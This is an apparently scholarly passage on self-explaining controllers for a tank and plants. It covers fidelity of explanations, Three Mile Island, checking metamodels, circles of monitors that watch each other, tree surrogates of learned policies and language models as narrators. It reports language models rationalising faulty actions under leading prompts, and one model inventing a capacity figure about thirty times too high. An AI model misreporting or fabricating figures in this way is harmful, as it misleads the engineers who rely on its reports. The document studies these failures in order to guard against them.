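Van de Merwe's dissertation includes a systematic review of 17 controlled experiments on transparency. In these experiments, transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding to mental workload when people responded to a system's proposals, as in Mercado's missions, or supervised a system as it worked. The results varied with the task, the type of system and how well the designers had integrated the extra information into the main displays. Poor integration could explain some of the trouble with separate panels.

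Bhaskara's earlier review of five military studies, including Mercado's, reached more cautious conclusions. Giving reasons usually improved performance, but adding further information sometimes undid the improvement. Neither workload nor response time seemed to change, and the results for trust and perceived usability were inconsistent.

Most of the military studies follow Chen and colleagues' Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency model. Its first level covers what the system is doing and intends to do, its second the reasoning, and its third the predicted outcome and the uncertainty. These levels correspond closely to the three questions that Wiener's pilots kept asking about their automation. Chen and colleagues allow that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and the expected result. In the tank example, the message would begin with "Valve shut until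 you reset it" and give the reason afterwards.

Skraaning and colleagues are the most sceptical. They accept some evidence that performance and trust improve from one level to the next, but find only sparse, weak effects on situation awareness and no consistent pattern for workload. They also object that different experiments put different contents under the same level, sometimes within one display, and say the scheme needs testing against a proper control condition. An average across such studies combines different treatments. This inconsistency affects much of the field, so the experiments below can reach different results without contradicting each other.

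| Experiment | Understanding | Trust | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues, vehicle missions | Not measured | Higher | No change | More right plans accepted and more wrong ones rejected |
| Selkowitz and colleagues, squad robot | Better with reasons and predictions, but not with uncertainty added | Higher with reasons | No change | Not the focus |
| Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, underwater vehicle | Rated highest with several brief reasons | No significant difference | Not measured | Not measured |
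| van de Merwe and colleagues, ships | Affected | Not measured | No change | Affected |
| Vogl and colleagues, Army aviators | Worse | No significant change | Higher | Worse multitasking and monitoring |

Skraaning and colleagues also defend automation that operators never notice. They mention electronic stability control in cars, which corrects a skid without telling the driver and, like anti-lock brakes, needs no supervisor. They think MCAS might conceivably have been acceptable as invisible automation if it had used several sensors and if maintenance and the cockpit displays had been better.

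### How few of the experiments test self-explanation

Nearly all of this evidence concerns the effects of giving operators more information. In the nuclear experiments, displays showed the activity of automatic devices. The navigators saw interface concepts for a prepared set of traffic situations. In the missions with unmanned vehicles, the experimenters had decided in advance when the recommendation would be wrong. The results show the tank's designers which kinds of information are worth giving, but not that a program can select that information correctly by itself when the valve closes.

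Vogl's automation comes somewhat closer, because its display reported on the workload estimates that triggered the changes of control. But the display was a status panel that did not answer questions. Gavriilidis and colleagues used a language model to turn a list of the robot's states into answers. The answers therefore depended on the robot's actual condition, though they came from a model trained on explanations written by a larger language model, not from the rules that steered the robot.

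Chiyah Garcia's program is the closest to the proposal. It stored a tree describing the vehicle's behaviour, compared it with the mission record and composed an answer to a "why" question. But the tree contained an expert's account of the vehicle, not the vehicle's own rules. The researchers consider this an advantage because the method works with any kind of autonomy. It also means that the explanations could be convincing without matching what the software had done, and a study in which people rate videos would not reveal the mismatch.

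None of these experiments put trained operators in charge of a plant whose controller computed its answers from a metamodel of its own rules. This is unsurprising because few such controllers exist, and Beyer and colleagues say there is no standard way to evaluate them. An evaluation for the tank could borrow from the better experiments by having licensed operators run a simulated plant with several interlocks. The valve would close because of real excess pressure in some runs, and because of a stuck valve, a maintenance hold or a faulty sensor in others.

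One group would have the program's answers, another would have a good status display, and a third would have the display and a short training course, as the cheaper alternative. The experimenters would record what the operators did about the valve, how long they took and what they missed elsewhere, and would ask them factual questions as well as for their opinions. The program's answer would have to be wrong in some runs, because only those runs can show whether operators who have come to rely on its explanations still notice errors.

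## When the metamodel is wrong, out of date or incomplete

A fair experiment on the tank's program needs some runs in which its answers are wrong. In ordinary use, wrong answers would occur on their own, because sensors fail, engineers edit software and designers overlook things.

Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, argue that people can trust an explanation only if it accurately reflects the system's knowledge and reasoning. They call this property fidelity. It concerns the match between the explanation and whatever in fact produced the action, so an explanation can have perfect fidelity to the controller and still be false about the tank. Four failures need separate treatment, since a remedy for one may do nothing for another:

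- The sensor is wrong.
- The program reports a command as though it were the result.
- Engineers change the software but not the metamodel.
- Something happens that the designers did not foresee.

### A wrong sensor

Suppose the true pressure at 14:02 is 5.2 bar, but the sensor reads 6.3. The interlock trips, and the program answers that the valve closed because the pressure reached 6.3 bar. This explanation correctly identifies the reading that tripped the interlock but gives the wrong tank pressure. As with MCAS, the wording "the sensor read 6.3 bar" would be accurate, but it wouldn't help the supervisor decide whether to believe the sensor.

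The plant model can help a little. If the inlet is shut and liquid is still draining, the gas above the liquid expands, so the model might predict that the pressure will fall by 0.2 bar in the next minute. If the reading stays at exactly 6.3 bar, the program can report that it doesn't match the prediction, but it cannot determine whether the sensor or the model is wrong.

The opposite error is more dangerous. If the sensor reads 5.2 bar when the true pressure is 6.3, the interlock does not trip and the valve opens to 90 percent, just as the supervisor expects. Nobody asks a question, and the program finds no odd behaviour to explain. The tank needs a second pressure sensor, because better explanations cannot fix this.

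### A command reported as the result

The tank's trace records the valve command and the valve position in separate columns. At 14:02:00 the command is already zero, but the valve is still 89 percent open. Without a position sensor, the program would have only the command, so its statement that "the valve closed" would be a guess. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania relied on a similar guess on 28 March 1979.

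Shortly after 4 a.m., the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped. The steam generators carry heat away from the reactor, so its cooling water heated up and expanded, raising the pressure. At 2,255 pounds per square inch a relief valve opened as designed to let out steam and water, and within seconds the reactor shut itself down. The valve should have closed 13 seconds after the pumps stopped, when the pressure had dropped to 2,205, but it stuck open.

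A light on the control panel showed that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the light indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators took it to mean that the valve was closed. Water and steam escaped for the next 2 hours and 22 minutes.

The plant's emergency pumps started automatically and poured in about 1,000 gallons a minute, which would have been enough. But the water level was rising in the pressurizer, the tank below the relief valve, partly because the cooling water was heating up and expanding. The operators had learned never to let that tank fill completely, and they took the rising level as a sign of too much water. They cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. Soon afterwards steam bubbles formed in the reactor and pushed more water into the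 pressurizer, raising the level further, and the operators began draining cooling water from the system. The top of the reactor core boiled dry and overheated, and the commission estimated that the metal cladding failed on about 90 percent of the fuel rods. Almost all the radioactive iodine released from the fuel stayed inside the plant, but the commission expected the accident to cost at least a billion dollars.

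The valve's indicator light was one of several causes. The commission also blamed poor training, inadequate procedures and a badly arranged control room, and concluded that leaving the emergency pumps running would have prevented the core damage even with the valve stuck open. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Three Mile Island Incident Summary 28 Mar 79* lists the lack of a position indicator for the valve among the root causes, since a "command to close" signal is no substitute for one.

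The operators also had evidence from the drain pipe behind the valve. One emergency procedure gave a temperature of 200°F there as the sign that the valve was open. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, recalled a reading of about 230, and the recorded values reached 285. But the pipe had often been close to 200 degrees because of a slight leak, and Zewe attributed the rest to heat left over from the valve's brief opening. A metamodel that copied the 200-degree rule from the procedures would have been unreliable too, because of the leak.

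If the plant had had a program like the tank's, with a metamodel that treated the light as a measurement, the program would have answered that the relief valve closed because the pressure had fallen to 2,205 pounds per square inch. That answer would have been as wrong as the operators' reading of the light, and probably more convincing because it included a reason and a figure. The metamodel therefore needs to record what each signal measures. The program could then have answered, "The controller ordered the relief valve to close. No instrument shows whether it did. The drain pipe is at 230 degrees." The operators would at least have known that the valve might not have closed.

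Even a position sensor leaves some doubt about whether a valve has closed, since it usually measures the movement of the stem, and the part that blocks the flow can break off the stem and stay where it is. The best evidence that a valve has closed is often its effect on the plant. For example, the tank level should fall faster with the inlet shut than it did with the inlet open.

### Software that changed

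Suppose the tank's valve wears and closes more slowly, so an engineer lowers the interlock's limit in the code from 6.0 to 5.7 bar and forgets the metamodel. What the supervisor then learns depends on the pressure when the question comes up:

| Pressure | Controller (limit 5.7 bar) | Metamodel's prediction (limit 6.0 bar) | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 bar | Leaves the valve to the level loop | The same | Correct |
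| 5.9 bar | Shuts the valve | Open | None, because the prediction does not match the trace |
| 6.3 bar | Shuts the valve | Shut | Right rule, wrong limit |

At 5.9 bar the program fails visibly and does little harm. At 6.3 bar its prediction matches the trace, so it reports an outdated limit without qualification. A supervisor who believes the report may plan to run the tank at 5.8 bar and cause another trip.

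A stored reason can go out of date even when nobody changes the software. If the engineer never lowers the limit, the code and the metamodel still agree, but the metamodel's figure of 1.0 bar for the pressure rise while the valve closes is no longer correct for the worn valve. Comparing commands cannot reveal this error because the reason never affects a command. The program would have to check the reason by measuring how far the pressure rises after each trip.

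According to Moore and Paris, no one can guarantee that explanations a programmer writes in advance will stay accurate as a system evolves. They want the explanation program to generate its text from the same stored knowledge that the system uses to solve problems, so that changes to that knowledge also appear in the explanations.

Often the description is wrong from the first day. *Systems, Models and Self-Awareness* (Sanz, Hernández and colleagues, 2010) describes how this happens in research on robots with human-like abilities. A programmer translates an incomplete design into code by hand, fills in what is missing, and then improvises fixes until the robot behaves. The programmer often does not add these fixes to the design, so the documents do not accurately describe the robot that passes the tests. A control engineer who adjusts a program during the first week of operation can easily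 leave the changes out of the design too.

### Events nobody planned for

Suppose compressed air holds the tank's inlet valve open and a spring closes it when the air fails. If the compressor stops, the trace shows a command of 89 percent and a position of zero. The program follows the steps it used for 14:02 and reports a valve fault, because the metamodel has no entry for the air supply and a valve fault is the closest cause on its list. The supervisor then sends a technician to repair a valve that works. It would be less satisfying but accurate to report that the valve moved without a command and that no stored rule explains why.

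The algorithm by Alkhiyami and colleagues, which explains mismatches between what one machine expects and what another does, has the same weakness. For a wind turbine, it chooses the explanation from a list of assumptions that engineers have written about wind speed, battery power and the turbine's response to them. It could never identify a damaged gearbox as the cause, because that is not on the list. The researchers leave explanations that point to other parts of the models for future work.

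A program that cannot explain an event can still explain that its knowledge is inadequate. *Distributed Meta-Management for Self-Protection and Self-Explanation* (Kennedy, 2008) gives the example of a robot that tries to lift a teacup that someone has stuck to the table. The robot's model of teacups predicts that the cup will lift easily. When the prediction fails, the robot can report that its knowledge does not fit the situation, and examine the cup and the table to find out why.

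The accident at Three Mile Island had a precedent, although it seems unforeseen. Several instruments went off their scales because nobody had designed them for such an accident, and George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, said he had never seen a high water level in the pressurizer together with low pressure. But in September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators there had also interfered with the emergency pumps because the level was rising. That reactor was at only 9 percent power, and the staff blocked the leak after about 20 minutes, so the consequences were minor.

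The manufacturer and the regulator both investigated, but neither told other plants what their operators should do in such a case. More than a year before the accident, one of the manufacturer's engineers wrote in an internal memo that the same event at full power would quite possibly uncover the core. Someone may likewise already know much of what is missing from a metamodel. A supplier that sells the same controller to fifty plants could add an entry after an incident at any of them, if someone has the job of doing so.

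### Fidelity and ease of understanding

An explanation that follows a system's reasoning exactly may be useless to a supervisor. In *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, Wick and Thompson (1992) object that most explanation programs produce little more than a trace of detailed problem-solving steps, which suits the engineers who maintain a system far better than the people who use it. They propose leaving the expert system unchanged and using a second program to explain its conclusions. This program builds its own chain of reasons from the data to the conclusion the expert system has already reached.

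Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, distinguishes the "line of reasoning", which the expert system followed, from the "line of explanation", which the second program constructs. If the real method is too complicated for a user, the second program may substitute one that is easier to understand. Wick compares this to human experts, who remember only part of how they solved a problem and fill the gaps from textbooks and other knowledge. He suspects that this freedom is one reason human explanations are so good. Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, used the approach to reconstruct possible justifications for machining plans.

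The main objection is that a program designed to produce plausible reasons can rationalise. Human experts who fill in the gaps can do this too, sincerely giving reasons that played no part in what they did.

Suppose the plant owner replaces the tank's level loop with software that minimises the cost of electricity for pumping, and every night at 22:00 it fills the tank well above 2.0 m. A separate explainer, working only from the readings and the valve's movements, reports that the controller is preparing for high demand in the morning. This explanation is sensible and fits every night on record. Then the cheap night rate ends, and the controller stops filling the tank at 22:00. A supervisor who believed the explanation will conclude that something has broken.

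An explanation that leaves out steps is incomplete, but it still has fidelity if every step it includes actually occurred. Moore and Paris simplified explanations this way in a program that advises people on improving their code. When it recommends replacing one command with another, it searches the stored differences between the two for the one that matters to the user's goal. It defines an unfamiliar term only if the definition seems necessary based on its record of the user. The explanation program selects and presents content from the adviser's own knowledge.

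Selecting parts of the real method to show is not enough when a person could follow none of it, as may be the case with controllers that learned their behaviour and with language models that describe their own reasoning. An explanation can instead be reconstructed by a different method, but this probably does not suit supervisors, because they have to predict what the controller will do, including when the two methods give different results. Wick reports that participants in a 1993 workshop thought reconstruction could answer even "what if" and "why not" questions for some kinds of user without access to the real method.

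Reconstruction is still useful as a check. Wick suggests that a program that tries to justify a rule the system learned from experience may find exceptions the learning missed. At the tank, a second program could independently work out what the valve should do and report any disagreement with the controller. The screen would have to label this as a second opinion so that nobody mistakes it for the controller's reason.

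### How to check fidelity

The simplest check is to run the metamodel alongside the controller. In every cycle, a checking program applies the metamodel's rules to the current readings and compares the predicted command with the one the controller sent. For the tank, this takes very little computation, and it works while the plant is in service, but it tests only the situations that arise. If the pressure limit is 5.7 bar in the code and 6.0 in the metamodel, their commands differ only when the pressure is between those values. If that happens for an hour a year, the error can easily go unnoticed for months.

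Engineers can look for such gaps by giving the same invented readings to the metamodel and to a copy of the controller's software that is not connected to the plant. Eleven pressures from 5.5 to 6.5 bar in steps of 0.1 would expose the changed limit, because their results differ at 5.8, 5.9 and 6.0. Changing the inputs also tests whether an explanation names the right cause. If an explanation gives the pressure as the cause, lowering the pressure alone should reopen the valve. If changing a reading that is not in the explanation also changes the command, the explanation has left out a cause.

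The readings are hard to choose. A pressure picked at random between 0 and 10 bar has a 3 percent chance of landing in the 0.3-bar gap, so a hundred such readings would all miss it about 5 percent of the time (0.97^100). If the engineer had changed the limit by only 0.03 bar, they would all miss it about 74 percent of the time. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical as inputs are added. Ten inputs with ten values each give ten billion combinations, which would take about 116 days to test at a thousand per second.

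The third approach tries to prevent the mismatch by having software generate both the controller's code and the metamodel from one specification written by engineers. Drechsler and colleagues require designers to guarantee that explanations are consistent with the system, and they propose carrying a simplified design model into service, which is a step towards this approach. Sanz and colleagues go further and would use the engineering models themselves as the controller's self-model, with tools that convert models into code and back. They describe this as work in progress. A single later edit by hand would break the link between code and metamodel, so the system should also store a digital fingerprint of the generated code. If the fingerprint of the running code differs, the system can warn the supervisor that its explanations may be out of date.

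A mistake in the shared specification passes all of these checks. If an engineer types 60 instead of 6.0, the interlock will never trip, the metamodel will match the code at every pressure, and the program will accurately report that the valve is open because the pressure is below the limit of 60 bar. That accuracy is still useful, because an alert supervisor who reads the explanation may notice the error. An explanation that gave the intended limit instead would hide it.

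### Can a controller describe itself completely?

All these checks compare the metamodel with the controller, but the tank's metamodel has no entry for the explaining program, which is also part of the system. To answer a supervisor who asks why the message at 14:02 left out the reset rule, the program needs a description of how it composes messages. A complete self-description would also have to cover the part of the program that stores and reads that description, and it is not obvious that this process of adding descriptions can end.

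In 1899 the American philosopher Josiah Royce posed the problem with a perfect map of England drawn on the ground in England. The map is part of England, so it must contain a picture of itself, which must contain another, and so on for ever. Royce was defending the idea of an actual infinity and did not regard this as a defect, but for anything finite the series has to stop. If a region 10 km across contains a map of itself at a scale of 1:1000, the map is 10 m across, the map on that map is 1 cm across, and the next is 0.01 mm across, too small to draw.

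A controller with limited memory would seem to be in the same position, but programs have a way out that maps lack, because a program can use one piece of text in two ways. The following instruction is an example in English:

> Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes it out again in full. The part in quotation marks describes the first part, and the first part specifies how to rebuild everything from that description, so the text doesn't need to contain a smaller copy of the whole. The mathematician Stephen Kleene proved a general version in 1938. His recursion theorem implies that a programmer can give any program access to its own complete text without changing what else the program does.

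A finite controller can, in principle, hold a full description of its own software, including the part that explains. In practice, it could read its own program file. That description would still lack the designers' reasons and any record of which hardware parts have worn out.

Having a program's text also doesn't guarantee being able to work out what the program will do. If the explaining program tried to predict its own next message by running its own text from the beginning, the copy would reach the same step and start another copy, and no message would ever appear. Henry Gordon Rice proved a much broader limit in 1953. Rice's theorem applies to any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks, that some programs have and others lack, such as never commanding an open valve when the pressure is above 6.0 bar. It states that no procedure can examine every possible program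 and always decide correctly whether it has the property.

The theorem covers all programs together and assumes unlimited memory, so proving a property of a particular controller can still be possible. An engineer can prove that the tank's two lines of code have the property, because the second line sets the valve to zero whenever the pressure is above 6.0 bar, whatever the first line did. A machine with a fixed amount of memory also has a finite number of states, so a program could in principle check them all. In practice there can be too many to check, since 300 bits of memory already allow about 10^90 states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

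Drechsler and colleagues describe a way to reduce the number of states to check. Designers have to verify a device for every way a customer might set it up, but after installation most of the settings are fixed. In an experiment with one light sensor and one light controller, filling in the known settings cut the states to check from 2^33, or about 8.6 billion, to 2^9, or 512. In further experiments, devices in service could prove properties of themselves that designers had been unable to prove in general beforehand. The proofs took from under a second to seven minutes. The tank's controller could similarly check its own interlock with the limit fixed at 6.0 bar, and repeat the check whenever somebody changes a setting.

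The last limit concerns the present state of the machine. In 1995 the philosopher of physics Thomas Breuer proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. For a finite controller, this follows from counting states. Suppose the controller has 1,000 bits of memory, and a monitoring part uses 600 of them. The monitor can be in 2^600 states, but the whole controller can be in 2^1,000. If the other 400 bits can vary while the monitor's bits stay the same, the monitor cannot distinguish some states of the whole controller.

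The monitor's 600 bits have ample room for an exact copy of the other 400, so the monitor can record everything about the part that moves the valve, though not everything about that part and itself together. That is enough to answer the question about 14:02. This is a good reason to keep the explaining program out of the control loop, because a complete account of the valve's behaviour doesn't need to include the program if nothing the program does can affect the valve.

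### Who checks the checker

Separating the explaining program from the controller leaves that program and its checks unsupervised. A monitor could compare the metamodel with the controller, but detecting an error in the monitor would require a second monitor, and so on, so the top level is always unchecked.

Kennedy's solution is to arrange the monitors in a circle. Every monitor is monitored by at least one other, so none is at the top. The aim was self-protection, since an attacker who disables the single top-level monitor of an ordinary system disables all its defences.

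Kennedy had earlier tested a simple version in a simulated world, where a vehicle collects treasure, avoids ditches and recharges its energy supply. The treasure gradually loses value, and the vehicle "dies" if the total falls below a minimum. The software consists of rules, and a monitor can read a log of which rules have recently run. Two monitors first learned the normal patterns of rules in a protected environment. Each then learned what a working monitor looks like by watching the other detect and repair faults in the vehicle's control software. After that, Kennedy injected faults anywhere, including into the monitors. If a pattern looked wrong and conditions in the world unexpectedly got worse, a monitor replaced the faulty component with a trusted backup. The method worked with two monitors, and also with three that each watched the other two and decided by majority vote.

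The third monitor is useful because two can deadlock. Kennedy describes a case in which one monitor attributes a fault to a certain reasoning step, while the other finds that the step was fine and the first monitor's diagnosis is mistaken. Letting whichever monitor decides first act and block the other avoids a clash, but it is risky when one of them may contain hostile code. A vote among three monitors resolves the disagreement, but it makes the system more complicated and harder for the monitors to learn.

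Voting helps only if the monitors make different mistakes. Suppose each of three monitors at the tank misjudges 5 percent of cases, independently of the others. At least two will then be wrong in about 0.7 percent of cases. But if all three use the same metamodel, and it is wrong in 2 percent of cases, they will all give the same wrong answer in those cases, and adding more monitors that use it won't help. Kennedy similarly argues that a second monitor can provide grounds for questioning the first only if it uses a different model or method. At the tank, one monitor could compare valve commands with the metamodel's rules, while another compares pressure readings with the plant model.

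A monitor that learns what is normal while a fault is present can learn to treat the fault as normal. At Three Mile Island, a leaking valve had kept a drain pipe hot for months, and the crew had become used to it. A monitor trained during those months would probably have treated the high temperature as normal too.

Kennedy argues, using worked examples, that such a circle of monitors could still give people a single, coherent explanation. One monitor would combine the others' findings into a narrative, and the others could interrupt and correct it. The simulated vehicle repaired itself but did not explain anything. Kennedy acknowledges that scaling the training up to large real systems is still a significant challenge.

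In their 2007 argument for self-models, Sanz and colleagues suggest a different way to end the regress. Each level of control that manages the one below has much the same structure, so a level whose model captures that structure could reason about itself as a controller of controllers. It could then reason about its own reasoning as far as its resources allow, without new machinery for each step. Kleene's theorem removes one objection, since it shows that a program can contain its own description. The proposal avoids the need to build more levels, but it doesn't make the top level more reliable. A faulty comparison routine that examines itself will use the faulty comparison and may well find nothing wrong, whereas Kennedy's monitors, though less elegant, can catch that fault.

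A plant owner can avoid an endless series of checks more cheaply by making the last check too simple to need another one. A mechanical pressure gauge on the tank, with no connection to the controller, has no software to fall out of date. It can stick or drift, but it is unlikely to do so at the same time and in the same direction as the electronic sensor. If the program reports 6.3 bar and the gauge shows 5.2, the supervisor has good reason to test both.

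## Controllers that learned their behaviour, and language models as explainers

Engineers could write the tank's metamodel because they had chosen every rule in the controller and could usually give the reasons. Many newer controllers learn their behaviour through training. Nobody wrote their rules, so the supplier has no list of rules and reasons to store.

### A policy without a design record

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts itself to collect more. The result is a policy, which assigns an action to every situation the program can observe. Training searches for the policy π with the highest expected total reward:

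J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the controller that replaces the tank's level loop and fills the tank at the cheap night rate was trained in a simulator. It reads the level, the pressure, the time and the electricity price, and sets the valve opening. During training, it lost reward when the level strayed from 2.0 m and when pumping was expensive. It now opens the valve to 80 percent every night at 22:00.

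The policy is usually a neural network. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, trained one to balance a pole on a moving cart in simulation. It has four inputs, two layers of 256 units and one output, with 67,329 adjustable numbers in total, which is very small by current standards. A supplier could store all of these numbers as a perfectly accurate description of the controller, but a supervisor could not learn from them why the controller did anything.

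People chose things such as the reward, the simulator and the network's size, and they can record their reasons. Those reasons explain why the tank's controller tends to save money, but not why it chose 80 percent over 60. They also don't show whether it responds to the price or to the clock, because the cheap rate always began at 22:00 in training. The controller has no explicit rules, whereas MYCIN had rules but lacked the reasons for them.

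The problem matters most where people must approve or correct the controller's actions. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) describes learned controllers that relieve overloaded power lines by changing the connections inside substations. These controllers can perform well on benchmarks, but operators also need to be able to audit their recommendations.

### Fitting a tree to the network

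The obvious substitute for the missing rules is a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the network and that people can read. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, fitted decision trees to networks that steer small teams of simulated drones towards targets on a grid. They ran the networks for 1,000 missions, recorded 100,000 pairs of situation and chosen action, and fitted a tree to the pairs. Then they tested each tree on 20,000 pairs it had not seen:

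Fidelity = (1/n) Σ 1[T(x) = π(x)]

The term in square brackets is 1 when the tree T and the network π choose the same action in situation x, and 0 otherwise, so fidelity here is the share of the n test situations in which they agree. For five drones, fidelity was 97.9 percent.

Much of that agreement depended on quantities that people designed. Trees that used the drones' 14 raw readings agreed with the networks only 78.2 percent of the time. Farooq and Iqbal reached the higher figure by designing 50 further quantities for the trees to use, such as the distance to the nearest target. An explanation from such a tree therefore uses terms that engineers chose, whether or not the network computes anything similar.

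The trees are also large, with about 1,800 tests each, but a supervisor who asks about a single event needs only one path, which has at most 15 tests. Auditors can extract the branches that lead to collisions, which have 8 to 15 tests each. Limiting the whole tree to ten levels reduced agreement to 91.2 percent.

A tank controller that makes a decision every ten seconds makes 8,640 a day, and a tree with 97.9 percent agreement would contradict it about 180 times. The disagreements in the drone study were also unevenly spread, with 68 percent occurring where at least three other drones were within communication range and only 7 percent close to a collision.

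Farooq and Iqbal also worked out how far the network's risk could exceed the tree's in the worst case:

p_network ≤ p_tree + H × ε

H is the number of steps in a mission and ε is the rate of disagreement. With a collision risk of 0.3 percent for the tree, 200 steps and 2.1 percent disagreement, the bound is about 4.2, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. They therefore simulated the networks directly. Collisions occurred in 0.2 percent of missions, close to the tree's figure, but the networks captured every target in 48.2 percent of missions, compared with 43.8 percent for the trees. They recommend monitoring the system while it runs in real use.

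At the tank, the program could run the tree alongside the network and withhold the tree's reason whenever their outputs differ. This check would still miss cases where the outputs match for different reasons, such as when the tree's output depends on the time and the network's depends on the price.

A surrogate, like a tree learned from the tank's logs, can miss the rare situations that matter most. To capture some of these, Al-Tamari and Kadour added random disturbances to their controller's actions, pushing the pole close to falling, and recorded how the network kept it upright. An earlier method, VIPER, puts the tree in control and records what the network would have done in each situation the tree reaches. It penalises each mistake by Q(s, a\*) − Q(s, T(s)), the estimated long-run reward lost by taking the tree's action T(s) in state s instead of the best action, a\*.

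How often a surrogate agrees with the network is a different measure from how well it controls. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports that one surrogate for Ms. Pac-Man agreed with the network 82.9 percent of the time but played badly, while one for Road Runner agreed only 54.7 percent of the time and played better than the network. So a supplier who shows that a tree controls the tank as well as the network does has not shown that the tree explains the network. Agreement can also be too easy to achieve. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) mentions a trained Ms. Pac-Man player that took the same action throughout its recorded games. A surrogate that always gave that action would agree with it 100 percent of the time in those games.

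The supplier could instead discard the network and let the tree control the tank, so that the explanation would come from the controller's actual rules. Al-Tamari and Kadour's seven-level tree kept the pole balanced in all 50 test runs. But it could apply only a limited set of forces, so it switched rapidly between pushing one way and the other, whereas the network had pushed smoothly. Balancing a pole is a toy problem, but the same rapid switching at the tank would wear out the valve. If a tree controls a plant well enough without this side effect, it is the better choice.

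### Describing only what people built

Beyer and colleagues point out that a system may be able to explain its behaviour without anyone examining the internals of a black-box component. The tank's metamodel could keep its entries for the parts, the interlock, the reset, the priority and the modes. The entry for the level loop would record that the controller is a trained network, what reward it was trained on, and that no rule exists.

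For the question about 14:02, this is nearly as good as the original, because the interlock shut the valve and engineers wrote the interlock. The program can still report what the level controller would have done, by running the network on the readings from 14:02 instead of applying the formula.

At 22:00 the answer is much less informative: "The trained level controller ordered 80 percent. No interlock or maintenance hold was active. Its training rewarded a level near 2.0 m and low pumping costs." This rules out a valve fault and a colleague's intervention, but little else. If the nightly filling sometimes pushes the pressure past 6.0 bar, the supervisor will get a correct explanation of each trip from the metamodel, but never an explanation of why the controller fills at night.

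### Learning the causes

Rörbeck argues in the master's thesis *Self-Explaining Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that neural networks cannot explain themselves because they learn correlations between inputs and outputs, not causes. On this view, a self-explaining system needs causal knowledge, the ability to inspect itself, an estimate of its own confidence, and a way to reason. Rörbeck looks for these features in AERA and NARS, two experimental reasoning systems that represent knowledge explicitly.

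The objection holds for a network that only turns readings into valve openings, but a program can learn the causes separately. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, started from a hand-drawn diagram of which variables influence which, and learned the strength of each influence while the controller trained. Their program explained an action by following the diagram from it to the reward. In a study with 120 people who watched a program play the strategy game StarCraft II, these explanations helped people predict its next moves better than the alternatives did.

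Such a diagram could show that opening the valve at night raises the tank's level, so less pumping is needed at the expensive rate. That is true of the tank, but it doesn't establish that the network responds to the price.

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) came closer to the controller's own reasons in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*. Some controllers choose by estimating the future reward of each possible action and taking the highest. If the designers split the reward into parts before training, the controller learns a separate estimate for each part. With invented figures for the tank:

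| Valve opening at 22:00 | Pumping cost | Level | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −3.0 | −2.0 | −5.0 |
| 30% | −7.0 | −0.5 | −7.5 |

The program can then answer that the controller opened the valve to 80 percent because it expected to save 4.0 on pumping and lose 1.5 on the level. This answer is faithful because the controller did choose by these totals, but it doesn't explain how the network arrived at them. To find out whether the price or the clock matters, the program can change the price in the inputs and see whether the choice changes. This test needs no metamodel and works on any network that engineers can run offline.

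According to Akbari and Drechsler, CIRCE fits a small decision tree to simulations of situations close to the event. Such a tree may be readable even when a tree for the whole policy is not, but the method needs a simulator that includes the plant.

### Language models as narrators

All these methods produce numbers, paths or diagrams, which a language model can turn into sentences. The language model only phrases the explanation, while another program controls the plant. Qian and colleagues use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to put their surrogates into words. In their method, a neural network first compresses each game image into 16 numbers, so the surrogate's conditions refer to quantities that no person defined. A language model could easily give these quantities the wrong names.

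Errors also accumulate from one step to the next. If a tree agrees with the network 97.9 percent of the time, and a narrator correctly describes 95 percent of the tree's paths, only about 93 percent of the explanations will be right, assuming the errors are independent.

*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) examines language models that explain the actions of a program managing an energy grid. At every step, the researchers fill a fixed prompt with the program's earlier estimate of the grid's state, the new observation, the updated estimate, a forecast, the gap and the chosen action. They instruct the model to act as an expert grid analyst and explain the action in one sentence. They tried models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, which are now old.

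The wording of the prompt probably affects the results as much as the choice of model. It asks why the program chose the action, which presupposes that the action was right, and it tells the model to focus on practical implications rather than the mathematics. The researchers therefore treat their error rates as upper limits for a prompt that encourages agreement. They had not yet tried asking whether the action was consistent with the readings. A tank narrator asked to explain why the valve closed could similarly justify a faulty closure.

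Language models used as explainers can also invent figures. *Grid-Mind* (2026) describes an assistant that assesses whether a power network can take new connections. When asked for the largest load that one point on a test network could carry, the language model answered about 127 megawatts without running the calculation. The verified limit was 3.9 megawatts. This single case doesn't establish an error rate, but an engineer who acted on the answer would have overloaded the network more than thirtyfold.

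The developers instructed the language model not to state specific values unless a calculation has produced them. A conventional program recognises questions about capacity and sends them straight to the calculation, bypassing the language model. Another program scans the finished answer for unsupported numbers.

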